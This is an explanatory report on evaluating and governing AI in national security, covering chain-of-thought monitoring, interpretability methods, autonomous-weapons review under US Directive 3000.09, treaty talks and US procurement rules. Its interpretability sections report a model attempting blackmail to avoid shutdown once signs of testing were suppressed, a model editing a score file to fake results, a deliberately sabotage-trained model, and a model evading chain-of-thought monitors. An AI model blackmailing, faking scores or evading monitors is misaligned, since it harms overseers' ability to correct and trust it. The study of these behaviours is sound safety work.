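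The quality of an agency's evidence also depends on what the supplier lets it see. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. That may go too far, because a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning before it. But an agency that receives only the final answer and a short justification has much worse evidence than one that receives the full text.

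*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. An agency can run the same check on the port by asking in one session whether an attack is likely and in another whether it is unlikely. If the model answers yes to both, the agency can't rely on the reasoning in at least one of the answers.

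The chain of thought may still help catch misconduct. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can be informative enough for this even if it is not a full account of the computation. A monitor that catches some bad behaviour is useful, provided nobody treats the absence of an alert as proof that the model behaved well. Even this use depends on models continuing to write reasoning that people can follow.

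It is no longer safe to assume that a model's chain of thought can be monitored reliably. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall, and that it found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text. It concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that the safety card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". It adds that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

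Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety experts who worry that other developers will copy Astra's design and take it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. A government customer could start by requiring in its own contracts that monitorability be measured again for each new version before its analysts use it.

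### Looking inside the model

A person with the weights can examine what happens between the reports and the rating. One recent method is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The lens uses the same kind of slope calculation as a saliency map, but applies it to this internal state. It measures how much a slight change in h would raise the score of each word the model could write, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get one table of numbers per layer, J. They then used U, the table with which the model itself turns its last layer into words. Leaving out a rescaling step,

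word scores = U × J × h

The highest-scoring words give a rough list of the concepts the model is ready to write about at that point, including some that never appear in its output.

A list like this could be as unreliable as a saliency map that only traces edges, so the researchers changed the internal state to see whether the output would change accordingly. In a simple example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation in a chain of thought, because the researchers altered the supposed cause and got the predicted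 effect.

The most important result for a buyer concerns behavioural tests. Gurnee and colleagues used a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, finds evidence of an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut it down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and in 71 percent of runs the model identified the scenario as a test in its written reasoning. The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns for about 30 such words. With these suppressed, the model mentioned a test in its reasoning in only 3 percent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7 percent.

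So part of the model's good behaviour depended on signs that the situation was artificial. The 7 percent doesn't predict what the delivered model would do in an office, since the researchers had altered the model, and in most of the altered runs it still declined on ethical grounds. But an agency that tests its port analyst on an invented port should expect the same difficulty, because a perfect score may partly reflect how obviously invented the port is. One remedy is to hide the test among real folders in daily use.

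Developers already use such methods before release. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, includes behavioural audits and tests for deception that it ran while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. In one case from the audit of that model, it was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values, though an investigator could also have found the edit in the log. The lens was more useful with a model that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained to write sabotaged code. The model's output on ordinary requests looked unremarkable, but the lens showed words such as "fraud" and "secretly" inside it that did not appear in an unmodified version. However, the researchers already knew in that case that there was something to find.

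Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually one word or part of one. Some of its lists make no sense to readers. The patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, according to Anthropic, and the model does much of its routine work without them. Nobody can yet predict which tasks will depend on them. A list also does not show how its concepts are related. If the lens showed "admiral", "harbour" and "danger" just before the port rating, the admiral's note might have raised the rating, or the model might have discounted the note. An inspector would have to suppress "admiral" and run the folder again to find out.

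Few buyers can carry out this kind of inspection themselves. Anthropic has published the code, so anyone can try the method on an open-weight model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes how an outsider reproduced a small example. But only the developer and those it admits have the weights of a closed model such as Claude, so a government depends on a report written by the seller. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of one such report, calls it thorough and honest about its limits, but objects that the models used as evaluators came largely from the same family as the model under test. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A contract could instead let government specialists or an independent laboratory run their own inspections on the supplier's premises.

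### Negative results

Sparse autoencoders, another widely used inspection method, have done poorly as a practical tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one human concept, such as a threat or a port. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using these features to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a small Google model, including requests disguised in ways that did not occur in the training examples. For comparison they used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, with weights learned from labelled examples.

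The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even with the new disguises. No single feature could separate them in the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it still found them useful for spotting faults in a dataset.

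Other tests reached similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple alternatives performed as well as the method, even on tasks where it had first looked promising. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A method can evidently reconstruct an internal state fairly well from the wrong features. A supplier's figure for a tool's reconstruction accuracy therefore does not prove to an agency that the tool's labels are true.

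Researchers disagree about how far the criticism extends. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the Google test was a poor measure of sparse autoencoders, because even a perfect breakdown into concepts might not make a better detector. He drew a broader lesson from such comparisons: when a simple method wins, people need interpretability of any kind less than they thought. He also does not count a probe as interpretability if it serves only as a detector. That seems right, and it matters for procurement. A probe could alert the agency when the port model's internal state resembles cases in which a senior officer's opinion changed the rating. The warning would be useful, but it would not explain how the model arrived at "likely".

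Researchers cannot currently give a full causal account of any frontier model's outputs. To turn the model's arithmetic into reasons, they would need a reliable way to break it down into concepts. Smith and colleagues doubt that current sparse autoencoders come close to providing this, and they are unsure whether a true set of concepts exists. Marks thinks a complete account may not be much more useful than a rough one, and that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough versions should be useful already. For now, a contract that demands "a full explanation of each output" either rules out every frontier model or encourages the supplier to deliver something that only looks like a full explanation.

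### Whether reliability can replace explanation

Some people would accept an AI model that nobody can explain if it has performed well enough in tests, much as regulators judge a drug mainly by trials of its benefits and harms and do not require a known mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Wood and Rebera make the related argument that soldiers can responsibly use systems they do not fully understand if they have sound judgment and a minimum of knowledge about how the system works. They think this judgment comes from character and experience and cannot be reduced to rules. If so, the human judgment they rely on is not fully explainable either, although an officer, unlike a model, can bear responsibility for a decision.

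The opposite position is that an explanation should be a condition of use. Braga and colleagues want the commander to be able to validate or reject each recommendation on its merits, which a success rate alone does not allow. If the port model is right nine times out of ten, the officer still cannot tell whether tonight's rating is the wrong one. She may also have to explain to a minister why she closed the port, and the minister will want to know about the armed group rather than the model's average accuracy. Applied strictly, though, this position would rule out every frontier language model, because nobody has shown that any of them explains its outputs faithfully. Rudin proposes using a readable model instead, but nobody has one that can summarise 40 reports.

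The comparison with medicines holds for some tasks, such as summarising old folders. An agency can have a model summarise thousands of them and have analysts check a random sample for errors. If the summaries of 300 randomly chosen folders contain no serious errors, the agency can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent for folders of that kind. With only 30 folders, it could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10 percent. Errors in a summary are also easy to correct because analysts can read the original reports. Tested reliability and citations therefore seem a good enough substitute for explaining how the model works internally.

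The comparison with drug trials holds much less well for the threat rating. Drug trials work because many patients have the same illness and their doctors see what happens to them, but attacks on ports are rare and differ from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse once researchers had suppressed the signs of a test, whereas a pill works the same way inside and outside a trial. A supplier may also replace a model several times a year, while an approved drug keeps its formula. Unlike a disease, an armed group can learn how an agency produces its warnings and plant reports to influence them.

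For ratings of rare events, the agency has too few cases to establish reliability and no explanation it can trust. More reasoning text from the model will not provide either. Wood and Rebera warn that an opaque system is more dangerous when it can also act without a person, so such a rating should not trigger anything automatically. They also describe judgment as a finite resource, which is a reason not to have one officer approve ratings all day. For the port, the officer can use the summary and its citations to find the reports that matter, read those, and write down her own probability before she sees the model's.

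## Approving autonomous weapons: US Directive 3000.09 and the declarations between states

An officer can check a doubtful threat rating before anyone acts on it, but an autonomous weapon goes straight from choosing a target to attacking it, so people have to do their checking beforehand. The United States has had a written procedure for approving such weapons since November 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. A revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023.

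Another revision appears to be overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but the department does not appear to have released a new version by early December. The 2023 text is probably still in force, though an unpublished update is possible. Officials may soon have many more weapons to review. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants a new command for drones and robots to begin work by October 2027.

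### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator", the Federation of American Scientists reported, but dropping "human" changed little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The definition does not depend on AI. It covers a gun that selects its own targets using hand-written rules, but not a missile that steers by neural network to targets a person has individually selected.

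A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's glossary counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank, so if an officer sends a missile to attack any tank of a given model, the missile selects the targets. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected targets, so a missile's classification can depend on how people use it.

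Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review if they have no mode intended to work autonomously. The directive also exempts some defensive weapons that fire at objects rather than people while an operator supervises and can intervene. An example would be a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than the crew could choose among them. Similar weapons may protect a base or an uncrewed vessel. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone's radio. Exempt weapons are still subject to the ordinary rules for buying, testing and legal review.

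Other systems fall outside the directive, including mines, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and cyber tools. Software that selects and attacks computers by itself therefore needs no approval under the directive. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber tools (DefenseScoop, 2023).

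The exclusion of systems "that are not weapon systems" probably matters more in daily use, because it covers planning tools and decision-support systems such as Maven. Suppose a program ranks 100 buildings as targets and an officer approves each one after ten seconds. Under the directive, the program is not a weapon system, and the missiles fired at the buildings are at most semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets. The directive sets no minimum for how much thought the officer must give each selection.

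A programme is usually the first to judge whether its own weapon needs senior review. The directive calls for a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The services can ask a working group of officials for advice, but they do not have to. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, wanted more clarity about who decides. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions should be updated because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

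### What the reviewers must see

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, which for most programmes begins after the preliminary design review. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve the weapon again, and so must the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The directive counts any operational use as fielding, so a service cannot avoid this second review by calling a weapon a prototype.

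| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations confirm that the weapon, training and tactics let them do so |
| Limits on attacks | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the risk | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes |
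| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials | Trials have assessed performance, including under enemy action, and engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They can understand the controls and have adequate training |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The testing rules also apply to exempt weapons. These rules require verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour and repeatedly try to break into the software. If engineers change a weapon after its operational tests, further tests must confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

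The directive requires officials to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it leaves the research and engineering chief to set minimum thresholds. This makes sense, since one figure could hardly suit both a ship's gun and a long-range drone. But a supplier or member of the public who reads the directive cannot tell how much evidence is enough. The directive also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can explain, without specifying what they must be able to explain or how well.

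### An invented drone in the review

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone with two modes. In one, an operator picks a tank on a video screen. In the other, the drone flies to an area five kilometres square, searches it for half an hour and dives on any vehicle that its classifier recognises as one of two models of tank. The search mode makes the drone autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. No exemption applies, because the drone is lethal and is meant for attack rather than defence.

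For the development review, the Army explains how the operator will set the area and the time limit, and how the drone will disarm itself if it strays or runs out of time. The reviewers ask what happens if the enemy jams the radio link. Nobody could then call the drone back, but this does not disqualify it if it keeps to its limits or breaks off the attack. They also ask about vehicles that are not targets. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use the T-72, so a tank's model does not identify its owner. The Army's plan therefore allows the search mode only where the commander knows there are no friendly tanks. The three officials approve development.

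Testers later fly the drone 60 times in clear weather over a range with tanks, lorries and tractors, and it never attacks the wrong vehicle. If the flights are a fair sample, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it would do so on fewer than about 5 percent of flights in those conditions:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

They make only ten flights in smoke, also without a mistake, for which the same calculation gives an upper limit of 26 percent. Simulations could cheaply add thousands of flights, but only a comparison with real ones would show whether the simulated smoke was realistic. The officials at the fielding review decide whether 5 percent is acceptable, and they might approve the search mode for clear weather only.

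Six months after fielding, enemy crews weld metal cages onto their tanks and the drone stops recognising them, so the engineers retrain the classifier. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The Army could argue that the drone still attacks the same two models of tank, while a sceptic could reply that a caged tank resembles a lorry carrying scaffolding. If the Army also wants the drone to attack rocket launchers, the targets have clearly changed and the new version must go through both reviews.

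If the military need is urgent, any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"

Directive 3000.09 requires that anyone who commands or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase, but it provides for weapons that choose their own targets, so the phrase cannot mean that a person must approve each strike. The judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where to send a drone, for how long and against what, given what she knows about the civilians nearby. The appropriate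 level depends on the situation. A warship's captain far from other traffic may need to do little more than decide when to switch on a defensive gun. A commander who sends a drone near a town needs recent information about the roads and a good reason to think the information will still be accurate half an hour later.

In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive does not require this for individual strikes, so the department could change the practice without changing the directive. According to the same report, an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

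The directive's supporters and critics largely agree about what it does. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon. In a follow-up, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that supporters thought a new flowchart and the working group had made a vague review process clear enough to follow. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, also thought the revision would help bring such weapons into service, but he criticized it for that. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objected that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop when it should control them.

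A clear review procedure can make careful officials more careful, but it can also help hurried officials approve weapons faster. Which effect is stronger depends on how often reviewers refuse approval, which the public cannot find out. According to Human Rights Watch, a 2019 Congressional Research Service report found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. This may be because no weapon had needed it, because developers had designed their weapons to avoid it, or because the reviews were secret. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

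Some members of Congress want to put the procedure into law and make the phrase more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June. The bill followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons. It would require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, that a fail-safe allows manual control, and that the system records the data and logic it used to select targets. It would also create a repository of reports on failures and near misses.

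These requirements are easier to check than the directive's "appropriate levels" of human judgment. A tester can time how long an operator takes to stop an attack, and an investigator can see whether the records exist. But supervision and a stop button may be useless once the enemy jams the radio link, so the bill might in effect restrict the hypothetical drone more than the directive does. The bill would rely on the department's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

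### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Most states must also review new weapons under international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own rules. The directive requires a legal review whenever the department plans to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review.

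A reviewing lawyer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. For a rifle, the lawyer can usually answer these questions without knowing who will fire it, because the user is responsible for telling soldiers from civilians. The hypothetical drone does part of this itself when it distinguishes a tank from a tractor, so the lawyer needs the engineers' test results. Its ten test flights in smoke are a weak basis for approving its use in those conditions.

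Those results may no longer apply once engineers retrain the classifier. A version that is better at finding caged tanks may also attack more farm machinery. A drone that engineers adjust each week will rarely be ready for use if every update needs a full review, but limiting full reviews to important updates requires someone who can identify them.

One answer is to agree in advance on what would reopen the legal review. Testers would run each update through a standard set of trials that includes civilian vehicles, and the review would reopen if the drone attacked the wrong vehicle more often than the lawyers had accepted. The testers would have to keep the trials secret and replace some of them regularly, or the engineers could end up tuning the drone to them. Any new use, such as operating near a town, would also reopen the review, regardless of the trial results.

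The Pentagon is already speeding up reviews of weapons that shoot down drones, many of which probably qualify for the defensive exemption. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* reprints the announcement of a memorandum from about October 2026. Under the memorandum, legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. The services will not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". This avoids unnecessary reviews when nothing relevant has changed, but with a neural network, someone has to run tests to determine whether anything has. The announcement does not specify who decides whether a change is material.

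Other states can rarely check any of this. Article 36 does not require a government to publish its reviews, and few governments have publicly described a regular procedure.

### Promises between states

The 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy repeats several of the directive's requirements. States that endorse it promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, auditable methods and documentation, and testing throughout a system's life. They also promise to train users about automation bias and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers all military AI, including the decision-support software that the directive leaves out. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including most NATO members, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. It is not legally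 binding, and no one inspects or grades the states that endorse it.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both supported the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states, not including China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, reportedly only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The texts had become more specific, which may have discouraged some governments, but the American refusal may have had more to do with the change of administration in 2025. These declarations also rely on each government to judge its own conduct.

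UN General Assembly votes can show how much support a rule has, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons do not bind states. It adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and Russia and India among those against. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee that called for negotiating an instrument, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or something weaker, which probably helps explain why the resolution had many more supporters than binding rules did at the weapons-convention talks a month later, where roughly 100 states wanted them.

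### The weapons-convention talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol. A group of government experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the November 2026 review conference, but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

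Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. According to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some formal sessions were also cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

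The parties reached a compromise early on November 21. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes beyond further discussion because the group is supposed to produce a text, but the parties would still have to adopt that text by consensus, and the states that opposed binding rules in November can do so again in 2028.

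The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The US directive contains neither prohibition. A weapon that targets soldiers would not qualify for the exemption for defence against objects, but the three officials could still approve it. States that joined a treaty on the Red Cross's terms could not approve such a weapon.

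InfoCom reports that some observers think supporters of a treaty should be ready to negotiate outside the convention. States did so for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and they would probably stay out of an early treaty on autonomous weapons too. A treaty without them could still bind many buyers and so affect what manufacturers can sell.

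Verifying a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard even if every major power joined it. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone with an autonomous search mode looks the same whether or not the mode is on, and an engineer could turn it on with a software update after the inspector has left. The inspector would need the software and the records of who selected each target, which armed forces keep secret from one another. A treaty could require each state to keep those records and show them to investigators after a suspicious attack, though this would not prevent a violation.

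## US rules for national security AI, from the 2024 framework to "any lawful use"

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not most of the AI that American soldiers and intelligence officers use, such as face recognition and language models. The Biden administration wrote rules for those tools in its October 2024 *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework, which accompanied a presidential memorandum on AI known as NSM-25, applied to AI in national security systems, which are roughly the government's computer systems for intelligence, military command and classified work.

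### Bans, safeguards and waivers in the 2024 framework

The framework banned some uses of AI. An agency could not issue an intelligence report based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers. It also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system had been rigorously tested and was overseen by trained people responsible for such estimates. Other bans, such as the one on using AI to "unlawfully suppress" free speech, mostly restated the law, so the framework made the most difference where it went beyond existing law.

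The 2024 framework allowed high-impact uses of AI, with safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a "principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. One example was identifying people in real time, from their faces or other physical features alone, for military or police action. Another was labelling someone a suspected terrorist when the label could affect that person's liberty or job.

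The language model that rates the threat to a port could have fallen under either the ban or the high-impact category. If the agency had sent out the model's summary without a warning, it would have broken the ban. If it had added the warning but no analyst had contributed, the summary would have been high-impact, because AI was the sole means of producing it. If an analyst had read the reports and written the assessment with the model's help, the agency would still have had to determine whether the model's rating was the principal basis for a risky decision, such as closing the port.

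Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to follow minimum practices. It had to write a risk assessment, and it was not supposed to use the tool if the expected benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. For the port model, the assessment might compare the tool with analysts working alone and list its known faults, such as invented citations. An agency that could not see the training data had to get a description of it from the supplier. The agency also had to test the tool in a realistic context and, "to the extent practicable", have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Operators needed training in how the tool fails, and the agency needed a way to counter automation bias. It also had to make clear who was accountable for decisions based on the AI's output and give staff a channel for reporting unsafe uses.

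An inspector could have checked much of this, for example by asking for the assessment and the training records. Agencies were also not supposed to use a tool if testing could not confirm that it worked. But the framework set no pass mark, and each agency largely judged its own results.

Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and a governance board of senior officials. Each agency also had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, with the purpose and risks of each. The chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for up to a year at a time, but had to give written reasons, such as that the practice would increase risks to safety or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the agency and the national security adviser within three days, and the department had to publish the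 number of waivers annually.

These waivers applied to the minimum practices and could not lift a ban. The Department of Homeland Security's current policy on its own use of AI is looser, allowing the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including a prohibition, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date.

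### What replaced the framework

The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the June 5 memorandum in which Trump also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but officials wrote the framework to fulfil a section of NSM-25, so it is hard to see what "associated guidance" would mean if it excluded the framework. The memorandum also orders agencies to revise the rules they adopted under the framework, and those rules may survive until they do. Nobody could have sued to keep the framework, because it stated that it created no enforceable rights.

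The memorandum gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until September 3, to write a replacement. Trump re-established the committee later in June (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). No replacement appears to be public. The government may have issued one in secret, since the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. If it has not, agencies currently have no common list of banned or high-impact uses.

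The memorandum itself requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also orders testing, and gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods for review. The only surveillance it forbids is that which is "unauthorized or unlawful".

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes the testing language as a sign that the administration has become more careful. Klare has a point, although much depends on the testing methods. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. This criticism seems fair, because the memorandum adds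 little to existing law on rights.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of Defense had already changed course on January 9, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that orders officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. The strategy also calls for models free of supplier policies that "may limit lawful military applications". According to Defense One (2026), a use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general.

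The department does not seem to have published the exact wording of the clause. LexBlog, a legal commentary site, noted that the strategy came out before the contract language did. The closest public text is a draft clause for civilian agencies from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office. Subject to Inquiry (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that this clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, what appears to be the same clause does not define "lawful Government purpose". A supplier that signed it would therefore be agreeing to uses that neither side had listed.

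The strategy also sets a target for the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes suppliers' ability to support this a "primary procurement criterion". A good argument for this target is that, without it, an intelligence analyst may have a worse model than someone with an ordinary subscription. Older models are often less accurate as well as less capable.

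But 30 days is a short time for testing, especially since it also has to cover installation and security approval. Suppose testers want to check 300 of a new model's folder summaries, a sample that could show an error rate below about 1 percent. At an hour per folder, two analysts would need about a month to test this one task. An automatic test could be much faster, but somebody has to prepare it before the model comes out.

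The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated barriers in testing, contracting and network approval as "operational risks". The strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intended. It offers no evidence for this claim, and which risk is greater surely depends on the task.

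In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the department, to cut about half its staff, saying some of its work was redundant. The services run most operational tests, so those tests can continue. But fewer people outside the services now check whether the tests were realistic, while the services have orders to move faster.

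Some newer internal rules are strict. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. The instruction treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. Developers must also record which models and versions they used, and an auditor can check all of these requirements.

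The department has also told buyers to demand documents from language-model suppliers, this time to enforce an order that models be truthful and politically neutral. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) relays a DefenseScoop report on the contract templates, which are dated October 20. Under the White House guidance behind the templates, a company that resells a model may have to reveal the filters and hidden instructions it has added. That information would also help testers find out why a model refuses a request or leaves something out. However, the guidance does not bind national security systems, and it is unclear whether the templates will.

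### What Congress has added

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements set by statute. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the department to form a team from several of its offices to assess and oversee AI models and to develop a common way of assessing them. The act left the department to set the standards.

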